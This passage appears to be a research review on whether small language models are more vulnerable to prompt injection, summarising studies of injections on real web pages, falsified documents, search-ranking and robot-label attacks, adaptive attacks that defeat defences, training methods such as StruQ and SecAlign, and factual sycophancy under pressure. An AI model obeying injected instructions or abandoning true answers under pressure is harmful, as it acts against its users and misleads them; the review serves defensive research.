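Two pairs of models also show that competence at ordinary tasks doesn't determine a model's attack success rate (ASR). LFM2.5-2.6B and Granite 4.2 8B have almost the same benign utility, 72.2% and 75.3%, but attacks succeeded in 12.4% of runs against LFM2.5-2.6B and 31.9% against Granite 4.2 8B. Qwen3.5-9B is the most capable of the 15 models at ordinary tasks, but its ASR is no higher than that of Qwen3-4B, which completes only a third of those tasks.

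### Injections on real web pages

Small models' limited ability protects them from some attacks, but not from those that only require them to write something. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with instructions that people outside the study had already planted on the web.

One study searched about half of a large public web archive, 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. After excluding matches that only discussed the subject, such as tutorials and news articles, it found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. It found another 3,312 injections through two services that scan internet-connected machines. The true number is probably higher, because the search could not find unusual wordings and would miss most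 injections in other languages.

Site operators themselves wrote roughly 80% of the injections in the archive, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content. The most common one is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are meant to get a good review for a product or a high score for a job applicant, or to expose bots that fill in applications. A few would be dangerous for an agent with a shell, including an order to use administrator rights to delete files. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page or server response that a browser doesn't display, so visitors would rarely notice them.

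Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 injections and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text, the page's HTML code, the server's raw response and a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the injection and whether it had pointed it out.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Error |
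|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8B) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium (8B to 70B) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (70B and above) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Most errors occurred because the page was too long for the model, and those failed runs could have hidden some susceptibility. Leaving them out raises the small models' rate to 5.0% and the others' to between 0.7% and 1.3%, so the gap remains. The difference between medium and large models is based on 12 and 14 successes and could easily be due to chance.

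How often models followed injections depended heavily on the form of the page. With plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the injections and the other classes followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that marks a passage as hidden, so a hidden instruction looks like an ordinary sentence. With the other three forms, small models still sometimes complied, but the medium and closed models hardly ever did. Agent harnesses often fetch pages as plain text because it takes fewer tokens, and saving tokens matters most for a small model with a short context.

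In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

The result is strong evidence about real injected text but weaker evidence about size. The small class pools only three models: Llama-3.1-8B, LFM-2 2.6B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, the last of which is smaller than most people would choose for an agent. Qwen3.5-9B, which fits on a laptop, counts as medium. The search also selected injections with well-known wording, which a model trained to recognise prompt injection is most likely to have seen. The models had no tools, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would have run a command.

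### Falsified compliance documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) found a much larger gap between small and commercial models. The study had five models turn industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and supplier quotes, into structured records. The attacks were instructions to insert a message, leave out information, change a fact, break the required format or reveal something confidential. A program searched each output for the text that a successful attack would produce.

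| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |

The last model name is uncertain because the paper's list of models has Claude 4.6 Sonnet instead. In half of the 3,000 trials, the attack was at the end of the prompt rather than inside the document. That isn't indirect prompt injection, since a model has good reason to treat the prompt as coming from its user. Attacks succeeded in 73.2% of trials when they were in the prompt and 57.0% when they were in the document. The paper doesn't break these rates down by model.

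If each model had equal numbers of trials with the attack in the prompt and in the document, the gap would remain when the two kinds are counted separately. Even if every attack in the prompt succeeded, attacks in the document must have succeeded in at least 68% of trials against Mistral-7B and 79% against Qwen2.5-7B. For Claude, the document rate could be at most about 21%.

Claude accepted falsified facts in 45% of trials, while every other kind of attack succeeded against it in at most 5%. GPT-4o accepted falsified facts in all its trials. A false price correction in a supplier's document doesn't look like an instruction, so a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents may still copy it.

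Llama-3.1-8B, at 85.5% here, carried out only 3.6% of the attacks on AgentDojo. The tasks and attacks differ in many ways, most obviously in that here the model only had to write a few words into a record. Its low rate on AgentDojo is therefore poor evidence that it recognises injected instructions as something to ignore, particularly since it also completed only 20.6% of the user's tasks there.

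### Manipulated search rankings

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model only had to name a document, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in one family, and the pattern was mixed in another. Small models therefore don't always do worse when an attack needs no tools.

They used language models to judge which document best answers a search query. They ran the model on clean documents, then inserted an attack into a document it had not chosen and ran it again. The attack succeeded if the model now chose that document. One attack replaced the task with an instruction to name that document as the most relevant. The other kept the task but changed the criterion for relevance so that it favored that document.

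The following rates come from 4,096 comparisons per test, excluding answers in an invalid format. The attack was at the end of the document.

| Model | Two documents, task replaced | Two documents, criterion changed | Four documents, criterion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% |
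| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% |

In Gemma 3, the attack success rate rises steeply up to 12 billion parameters and then mostly levels off. In Qwen3, the effect of size depends on the attack. When the model compared two documents, injections that replaced the task succeeded almost every time at every size. Injections that changed the criterion usually succeeded more often against larger models, but in comparisons between two documents they succeeded 75.3% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B and only 3.3% against Qwen3-1.7B.

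Better tool use can't explain the rise in Gemma 3, because naming a document takes no more skill when the attacker asks for it than when the user does. A larger model is probably more sensitive to what the documents say, including a sentence that redefines relevance. The smallest Gemma model's choice may also have depended too little on the documents for any change in them to affect it. Either way, the smallest model's low rate would result from doing the task badly.

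Yin and colleagues also tested two Flan-T5 models, an older type in which one part of the network reads the whole prompt and another part writes the answer. The models' average rates were about 3% at both 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 8% to 50% for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of similar size. Yin and colleagues think that reading the prompt as a whole makes the models more robust. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently, and it couldn't produce a valid answer when asked to rank four documents, so its rates may be low partly because its ability to follow instructions is limited.

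The tests also show that total parameter count is the better guide to susceptibility, as it is to memory use, for a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its average rate was 84.8%, almost the same as the 83.6% of Qwen3-32B and far above the 43.5% of Qwen3-1.7B.

### Robots, commercial agents and selected runs

Three other studies are often relevant to claims about size, but their designs limit what they can contribute.

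Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested three attacks written on labels that a simulated robot read with its camera. The robot's task was to drive to zone A, and the attacker wanted it to go to zone B. Gemma-3n-E4B, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B both obeyed all three attacks in every run. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ignored a plain order to disregard the previous instruction, but always obeyed the other two attacks, which imitated system messages or formatting marks.

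Dorzhiev concludes that robustness depends on the model and not on its size. He ran each attack 100 times per model, but random sampling was off, so 100 runs of the same sentence are closer to one test than to 100. The robot's legitimate orders also came from the same labels as the attacks, so the model could not use the source to tell which order to obey. Dorzhiev warns that the models differed in family, training and provider as well as size. The study shows little more than that larger models are not always safer.

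Yu and colleagues tested three undefended models of similar size before editing the models' internal states. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, attacks succeeded in 34.6% of runs against Qwen-2.5-7B, 32.5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 82.5% against Gemma-2-9B. Model family again seems to matter more than size, but the Gemma test may have used a different selection of attacked runs. That could make a large difference, since Qwen's rate was 84.4% on a different set.

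*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition with better attacks than any of these studies, because 464 people wrote them and could revise them after seeing how an agent responded. Attack success rates across 13 commercial and large open-weight models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability correlated only weakly with robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack even though it was highly capable.

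None of the 13 models was small, so the competition can't show how robustness changes between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Its rates also can't be compared directly with AgentDojo's, because they count every attempt, including early failures that a participant later improved, and because a successful attack usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. A rate of 0.5% per attempt is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

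### Why the findings differ

The studies that find larger models more susceptible mostly compare models from one family, while those that find small models more susceptible mostly compare small open-weight models with larger models from other developers. Both results can be right because the comparisons are different.

Developers usually train every size in a model family with similar data and methods. The larger models follow instructions more reliably and use tools better, and both improvements help an attacker if the training does little to stop the models from following instructions in tool output. The ASR would have stayed level as Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters only if the 32B model had tried to follow the injected instruction about three quarters less often than the 1.7B model. This again assumes that the ability to complete attacks grew with benign utility.

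Models from different developers differ in training as well as size. Training specifically against prompt injection can more than offset the effect of greater competence, and this is the most likely reason Claude resisted most attacks on compliance documents while the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models followed most of them. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Claude differs from those models in nearly every other respect too. A proper test would train the same model with and without examples of prompt injection.

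Greater competence can also raise the ASR only up to a point. Qwen3.5-4B already completes 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so a larger version can hardly become better at carrying out attacks of similar difficulty. Any change in how often the model tries to follow the injected instruction then affects the ASR almost directly, which may be why the 9-billion-parameter version had a lower ASR. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the same benign utility as Qwen3.5-4B, had a slightly higher ASR of 22.7%.

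Qwen3-1.7B carried out few attacks because it could carry out few tasks of any kind. People who run agents on a laptop lose this accidental protection with newer models, because a current 4-billion-parameter model doesn't fail at tasks or attacks often enough to provide it. Small models still do badly on harder work in a shell, so their inability may protect users there for somewhat longer, but only against attacks that need several difficult steps.

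### What else varies with size

#### Age and provider

The three small models in the compliance-document study were released in 2023 and 2024, and the Claude model is about two years newer. Part of the gap in their results may therefore come from progress over time rather than model size. A newer small model could do better, but the study doesn't show how much better.

Commercial models run on their developer's servers, where separate filters may inspect the input or output. A researcher who sends a prompt to such a service tests the model and any filters together. An open-weight model on the user's own machine has no filter unless the user installs one.

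Models in the same comparison can run with different settings. In the public competition, most models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ran with thinking switched off, but Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. Opus had a lower attack success rate than the smaller Haiku (0.5% against 1.3%), but the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

#### Type of attack

Xu and colleagues tried two further attacks on eight of their models. In the first, they instructed the agent to open a web address belonging to the attacker, which can leak data if the agent puts it in the address. This succeeded in 85 of 168 undefended runs (50.6%). In the second, they planted a record, such as a file or an email, with the same description as the record the user had asked about, and instructed the agent to act on the planted one. This succeeded in 49 of 104 runs (47.1%).

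The standard attack succeeded in only 16.9% of runs against the same eight models. The user tasks differed, but changing the attack can matter as much as moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. Opening an address takes one call to a read-only tool, so even a weak agent can usually do it.

#### Precision and software

Yin and colleagues ran all their open-weight models at 16-bit precision, while many laptop users run 4-bit versions. None of the comparisons above varies only a model's precision, so they can't show whether quantisation makes a small model easier or harder to attack.

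The software that runs the model can matter too. Yin and colleagues repeated an earlier ranking study by Qian and colleagues with the same models, attacks and data, but on different hardware and a newer version of the same serving software. Most results agreed closely, but the exceptions included the two smallest models. In the repeat, the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 92.1% to 73.0% with four documents and a replaced task, while the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 61.7% to 83.8% with a changed criterion. Yin and colleagues suspect subtle differences between the set-ups but couldn't identify them. A 20-point gap between two small models is therefore hard to interpret when the figures come from different laboratories.

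## What safety training covers in small models

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google tested every size of Gemma 4 for harmful output and found few violations of its policies. Yet Gemma 4 12B carried out more of the AgentDojo attacks than any other model that Xu and colleagues tested. These results can both be right because Google measured whether the model produces content it should withhold, while Xu and colleagues measured whether it acts on instructions from someone with no authority over it. Developers have to train for these two behaviors separately.

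### Three kinds of training

In *refusal training*, the developer collects requests for harmful content or acts and rewards the model for declining them. The model learns to judge a request by the content or act requested.

In *instruction-hierarchy training*, the developer rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked role when instructions from different roles conflict. For example, the system prompt might forbid the model to reveal a discount code that the user demands. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed this method, with the system prompt ranked highest and tool output lowest.

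*Injection training* uses tool results or documents that contain a planted instruction. The developer rewards the model for finishing the user's task as though the instruction weren't there.

| Training | Typical example | What the developer rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user asks for a program that steals passwords | The model declines |
| Instruction hierarchy | The user asks for something the system prompt forbids | The model keeps to the system prompt |
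| Injection | A file tells the model to upload another file | The model completes the user's task and uploads nothing |

The instruction hierarchy covers prompt injection in principle, because it ranks tool output lowest, but in practice the result depends on the training examples. If every conflict in those examples is between a system prompt and a user, the model is not trained on commands that appear in files or other tool output. Its developer can still truthfully report that it received hierarchy training.

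### Why refusal training doesn't cover the upload

In the project folder example, the contractor's notes tell the agent to upload a file. Uploading a file is an ordinary act that people ask agents to perform every day. It is wrong here only because the user didn't ask for it. The right response depends on both the request and its source:

| Request | From the user | In the contractor's notes |
|---|---|---|
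| Upload a file to a server | Do it | Ignore it |
| Write a program that steals passwords | Refuse | Ignore it |

Refusal training uses only examples from the "From the user" column. These give the model practice in telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the upload request is harmless in content. To ignore it, the model has to recognize that it came from the notes and not from the user, which no example in that column requires.

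If a developer extended refusal training to uploads, the model would also refuse to back up a user's own files. Developers work hard to avoid such unjustified refusals. Google, for instance, aimed to keep them low in Gemma 4 while improving the model's safety. Training against unjustified refusals makes a model more willing to perform ordinary actions, and an injected instruction can request any of them.

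Refusal training helps when the attacker's goal looks harmful no matter who requests it. In the skill-file benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out plainly harmful injections far less often than ambiguous ones. Credentials are a borderline case, because any request to send them out may look suspicious. The contractor can avoid that suspicion by asking for a client's contract instead.

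Refusal tests can also hide the problem. Jaiswal and colleagues counted a response as safe if the model declined or produced nothing, which is reasonable for a test of forbidden content. But an agent that returns an empty answer when it reads the contractor's notes has failed to summarize them, so the attacker has still stopped the user's work.

### What developers report

A developer's technical report is usually the best public evidence of how a small model was trained. The reports on Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 describe training for instruction following and tool use in far more detail than they describe any training against misuse.

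#### Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists five kinds of content that Google's safety policies are meant to prevent: sexual abuse material involving children, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech, and harassment. Google filtered its training data and trained the models to follow these policies. All five categories concern what a model writes, and none covers an agent running a command that uploads a contract.

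Google ran its safety tests without any filters around the models, so the results apply to the models as a laptop user downloads them. It reports minimal violations at every size and an improvement over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. Its report doesn't describe any test of prompt injection.

It does give scores for instruction following. On IFEval, which uses instructions a program can check, such as a word limit, the E2B, E4B and 12B models scored 94.6%, 96.7% and 97.2%. On the harder IFBench, they scored 38%, 44% and 74%. Gemma 4 E2B therefore follows simple instructions almost as well as the 12B model, yet it hardly ever carried out the standard AgentDojo attack. A high score for following a user's simple instructions doesn't show whether a model will follow instructions injected by an attacker.

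Google also included training examples that encourage the model to attribute statements to the text in its context, hedge, and decline to answer when it doesn't know. Google describes these examples as a way to reduce invented facts and reports their effect only on factual accuracy. They might also help against injection, because attribution requires some tracking of where information came from.

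#### Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after initial training on general text. The first two teach the large models to reason, the third adds a mode without visible reasoning, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the attempts that earn higher rewards.

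The fourth stage covers instruction following, output formats, preferences in open-ended conversation, tool use, and specialised work such as answering from retrieved documents. During tool-use training, the model made complete sequences of calls and received real results from its environment. On Alibaba's own test of tool calls, this stage raised Qwen3-32B's score from 70.4 to 85.5 with thinking on and from 73.2 to 86.5 with thinking off.

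Training of this kind could make a model either more or less vulnerable to injection. If some of the tool results contained planted instructions, the reward could have discouraged the model from obeying them. If none did, nothing penalised obedience, and the model may even have learned that directions in tool output are useful, as they are when an error message names the command to run next. The report describes no planted instructions, and for retrieved documents it mentions only rewards for accurate and appropriate answers.

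Qwen3's training in obedience is broad enough to cover the short flags that users type to switch its reasoning on or off. Alibaba inserted several contradictory flags into training conversations and trained the model to obey the last one. An injected instruction also arrives after the user's request, so the model might favor it for the same reason. The flags were in users' own messages, though, so the training may not carry over to text in files. A developer would have to test whether it does.

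Alibaba trained the versions that fit on a laptop, 0.6B to 14B, by *distillation* instead of the four stages. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher".

#### Ministral 3

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral AI made them by repeatedly removing parts of a 24-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate the original. It then fine-tuned them on examples of instruction following, with the larger Mistral Medium 3 as teacher.

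In the last stage, the model wrote two responses to each prompt, a second model predicted which one people would prefer, and training made the first model more likely to write responses like that one. A response stuck in an endless loop automatically counted as the worse one. Mistral AI let the model execute tool calls while writing these responses, which improved its tool use.

The published tests cover knowledge, mathematics, code, images and conversation. They include neither refusals nor injections.

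#### Llama 3 and gpt-oss-20b

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measures how often the models produce content that violates Meta's policies and how often they refuse harmless requests. It also tests prompt injection on large versions of the model, up to 405 billion parameters.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (2025) goes further than the other reports, because OpenAI says it trained both models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Both models did worse than OpenAI's o4-mini on the card's injection test, which puts the attack in a user message that tries to override the system prompt. In the shell test by Ye and colleagues, where the attack is in tool output, gpt-oss-20b acted on an ordinary injected command in 26% of runs.

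#### The disclosures compared

| Report | Instruction or tool training | Tests of harmful requests | Tests of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Both | Yes, without figures | None described |
| Qwen3 | Both, passed to small models by distillation | None described | None described |
| Ministral 3 | Both | None described | None described |
| Llama 3 | Both | Yes | Yes, on large versions |
| gpt-oss-20b | Both | Yes | Yes, in user messages |

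"None described" means that information is missing. Technical reports are written partly to promote a model, and they leave out much of the work. Alibaba and Mistral AI may well have trained their models to refuse harmful requests, and any of these developers may have included injected tool output in their training data without mentioning it.

Attack success rates don't show whether a small model was trained to resist prompt injection, because a low rate can come from weak tool use and a high rate can occur despite some training.

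The table shows that none of these reports gives an attack success rate for injected tool output in a model that fits on an ordinary laptop, so a user choosing among small models can't use the reports to compare their resistance to prompt injection.

### Training a model to ignore injected text

Researchers have shown that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can be trained to resist prompt injection. Three training methods, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, come from overlapping teams and build on one another.

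#### StruQ

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) point out in *StruQ* that most applications start with the instruction and the data as separate text, but lose the distinction when they join the two into one prompt. Their method keeps the two apart and trains the model to use that separation.

1. A program in front of the model puts the instruction and the data into separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers. It deletes anything in the data that imitates a marker.
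2. The developer takes an ordinary set of training examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good answer.
3. In some of these examples, the developer adds an instruction from an unrelated example to the data. The correct answer stays the same.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the mixture in the usual way.

A training example based on the project folder might include a request to summarise the meeting notes, with a line added to the notes asking for a poem about autumn. The correct answer would be just the summary. Because the added instruction is harmless, the model can't get the example right by recognising danger. It has to learn not to follow instructions in the data part.

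This design directly addresses the weakness of refusal training. The developer also does not need to collect real attacks, because any instruction can serve as the injected one.

#### SecAlign

StruQ's training shows the model only right answers, while *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also shows it wrong ones. For every input *x* with an injected instruction, the developer prepares an answer to the user's instruction, *y*ᵤ, and an answer to the attacker's, *y*ₐ. Training makes *y*ᵤ more likely and *y*ₐ less likely.

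The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers already use to make models more helpful. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y* to input *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) for the probability before training. The change in the model's preference for the user's answer is

*m* = log [π(*y*ᵤ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ᵤ | *x*)] − log [π(*y*ₐ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ₐ | *x*)]

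and training minimises

*L* = −log σ(β*m*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a given change in *m*. Before training, the two models are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the summary by 5 and lowers that of the poem by 15. Then *m* is 20, and the loss falls to about 0.13. As in this invented example, most of the gain can come from making the attacker's answer less likely. StruQ's ordinary fine-tuning lowers the probability of that answer only indirectly.

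Dividing by π₀ makes the loss depend on how far the model has moved from its original state. Once *m* is large, the loss hardly changes, so further training changes the model little, which helps preserve its other abilities.

#### Results at 8 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an injected instruction to print a particular word. Their most successful attack worked 45% of the time after StruQ training and 8% of the time after SecAlign training. The attacks included automated searches for effective wording that were not used in training.

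Neither method reduced utility much. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, the score fell by about 4.5% with StruQ and stayed about the same with SecAlign.

Printing a word takes no skill, so a weak model can't pass this test through incompetence, and the drop must come from following fewer injected instructions. Because the task is so simple, the test also gives little information about an agent that reads ten files and runs shell commands. At a rate of 8%, an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

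#### Meta-SecAlign

*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applies the recipe to complete chat models and publishes the weights. The 8-billion-parameter version starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 70-billion version from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

The developers add a role for untrusted data to the chat template, below the system and user roles. They vary the position of the injected instruction in the data so that the model can't learn to just ignore the last sentence. They use the original model's responses as the preferred answers, which keeps the trained model close to its earlier style and quality.

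The training data contains general instructions and no agent tasks, but the resistance carries over to tool calls and web navigation. This is useful for small models because developers can produce such data cheaply, without building simulated workplaces.

The 8-billion-parameter version is harder to judge as an agent. The model it was trained from completes only about a fifth of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and carries out few of the attacks, so the benchmark can't show much improvement in resistance. Granite 4.2 8B or Gemma 4 12B would be a much better test of the training recipe, because both are capable and often hijacked.

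The protection also depends on where the harness puts file contents. The training doesn't cover file contents placed in the user's message, and it may not cover those placed in an ordinary tool role.

#### Adaptive attacks

Defences work much less well against attacks designed around them. In *May I Have Your Attention?* (2025), Pandya and colleagues used the weights of models trained with StruQ and SecAlign to find text that shifted the models' attention towards the injected instruction. Their attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time.

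*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, with attacks repeatedly refined against each defended system. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the defences' developers had generally reported attack success rates near zero.

Injection training is still useful despite these results. The contractor who adds one line to his notes probably isn't running an optimisation program, and a model that ignores ordinary injections stops most such attempts. But training only changes how likely each response is. The agent can still make the upload call, and someone with a copy of the weights can search offline for wording that makes the call likely again.

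### Why small models might lack this training

If injection training works against ordinary attacks on models with 8 billion parameters, there are three plausible reasons why some small models still follow injected instructions. More than one may be true.

#### Limited capacity

Jaiswal and colleagues clearly state the first explanation, which is that safety and everything else a small model learns must share a limited number of parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model has less room for both general language skills and patterns of refusal. They present this as background without testing it, and they focus mainly on refusals.

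Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion one to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at telling hostile requests from borderline ones. These findings concern refusal, but training against prompt injection requires models to make similar distinctions.

Mistral AI's results also suggest that the same training can achieve less at 3 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Preference training clearly improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on public tests of conversation. It brought the 3-billion model no significant gain on those tests, although the company's human raters preferred the model after this training. The 3-billion model was also more sensitive to training settings, and ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning made it repetitive until Mistral AI added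 a teacher model.

There is also evidence against a simple lack of capacity. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can track message roles, so role tracking needs very little capacity. SecAlign's results show that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model can learn to ignore most injected instructions without becoming noticeably less helpful. Limited capacity is therefore a more likely explanation below about 4 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

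#### Sycophancy as indirect evidence

The largest relevant comparison across small model sizes is about a different weakness, how often a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt endorses a false one. For *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Many came in two versions, a *base* model trained only to continue text and an *instruction-tuned* one that the developer then trained further.

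The models chose between a true and a false answer to a factual question. De Marez and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without pressure, then added a sentence such as an expert's endorsement of the false answer. They measured the preference for the truth as

*S* = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The model's *truth margin* is the value of *S* without pressure. The added sentence changes *S*, and the model switches to the false answer if the sentence lowers *S* by more than the margin. If the margin were 3, for example, a drop of 2 would leave the answer unchanged and a drop of 4 would reverse it. A model can therefore become more robust if its margin grows or if pressure changes *S* less.

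An expert's endorsement reversed 55% of the answers, and a random person's reversed 46%. Sentences that gave only a social setting, such as saying that the user is a professor, reversed fewer than 1%. The models reacted to being told what to answer rather than to the social setting.

The effect of instruction tuning depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models, testing each model under the kind of pressure that worked best on it. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. The benefit was statistically clear above 7 billion parameters but not reliable below that size. Among models under 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the worst-case rate by a median of 42 percentage points when it did harm and lowered it by a median of 9 points when it helped.

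The two components help explain the reversal. Tuning generally increased the truth margin, but only modestly in the smallest models. It also made models of up to 2 billion parameters more sensitive to pressure relative to the strength of their own preferences. When De Marez and colleagues removed the average differences between base and tuned models in both components, the interaction between size and tuning accounted for about 80% less of the variation.

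Tuning against injection might similarly make a very small model respond to any instruction before it makes the model keep to the user's task. SecAlign's loss widens a similar margin, between the answer to the user and the answer to the attacker, and an adaptive attacker looks for text that shifts the model toward the attacker's answer by more than that margin.

The sycophancy study is only a partial analogy for prompt injection, because it put the pressure in the main prompt, where a model has some reason to take it seriously, and the model only chose between two answers. The study also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers often train small and large models differently. Alibaba trained Qwen3-14B, the exception among the larger models, by distillation. That may be a coincidence, but the training method could account for part of the apparent effect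 of size.

#### Developers' priorities

Another possibility is that developers could train small models to resist injection but mostly prioritize other goals. Developers compete on published benchmarks, and the reports on Qwen3 and Ministral 3 give pages of scores for mathematics, code and conversation. Developers can easily advertise gains in those scores, but the usual comparisons don't include resistance to injected instructions.

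Google also treats safety as partly the application developer's responsibility. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* calls for a "system-level approach" and encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own product. That advice is sensible for a company with a security team, but a person who downloads the model to a laptop and connects it to a ready-made harness may not add any safeguards.

Training models to resist injection doesn't seem prohibitively expensive. Mistral AI already trains Ministral 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with tools running. It could adapt this training by planting instructions in some tool results and marking any response that obeys them as rejected, as it already does with responses that loop endlessly. Alibaba could make the same change to its reinforcement learning, which uses real tool results.

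This explanation fits the evidence at about 8 billion parameters better than the others, but it relies partly on what developers leave out of their reports. If it turned out that Alibaba had included thousands of injected tool results in Qwen3's training, we would have to look for another cause.

#### Distillation without caution

The third explanation is that a small model copies its teacher's skill but not its caution. In the second phase of Qwen3's distillation, the student writes its own response to each prompt, and training moves its probability for every next token closer to the teacher's. In simplified form, the loss is

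*L* = average over prompts *x* in the training set of KL(student, teacher | *x*),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The loss includes only the prompts in the training set. If none of them contains an injected tool result, the student never sees how the teacher would respond to one. It might still learn some caution from related examples, but nothing in the loss requires it.

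Distillation copies ordinary skills very well. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B scored 83.0 on IFEval and Qwen3-32B, one of its two teachers, scored 83.2. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, they scored 60.2 and 63.0. When Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, distillation gave better results in 1,800 GPU hours than reinforcement learning did in 17,920. Savings of that size give developers a strong reason to use distillation for small models.

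Qwen3-32B, one of the two teachers for the smaller Qwen3 models, may not have been very cautious itself, though. It carried out more of the AgentDojo attacks than Qwen3-8B, probably because it is the more competent agent, and nothing suggests that it was much better at ignoring injected instructions. The other teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, might have been better at this. Distillation is a better explanation for a small model's weakness when the same developer's large model clearly resists injection.

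Distillation could also make small models more resistant to prompt injection. *Ministral 3* found that a teacher with preference training always produced a substantially better student than one without it, and that the advantage persisted after the student's own preference training. If the teacher had learned to ignore injected text and the distillation prompts included examples of it, a small model could probably learn to do the same.

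### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about experiments that a developer or a well-equipped university group could run:

| Experiment | Limited capacity | Developers' priorities | Distillation without caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the large model in the same family | It resists | It often follows injections too | It resists |
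| Train several sizes on the same injected examples | Small models gain less or lose more utility | All sizes gain about as much | All sizes gain about as much |
| Distil a resistant teacher using prompts with injected tool output | The student still lags behind | The student improves | The student catches up |

Each experiment should compare how often a model completes the same task when the attacker requests it and when the user does, as Edelman and colleagues did. Otherwise, weak tool use could be mistaken for resistance to prompt injection.

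Of the three experiments, only the attack on the large model has much existing evidence. In Qwen3, the large model also follows injections, which is evidence against either capacity or distillation being the main reason the small models do, though other families could differ.

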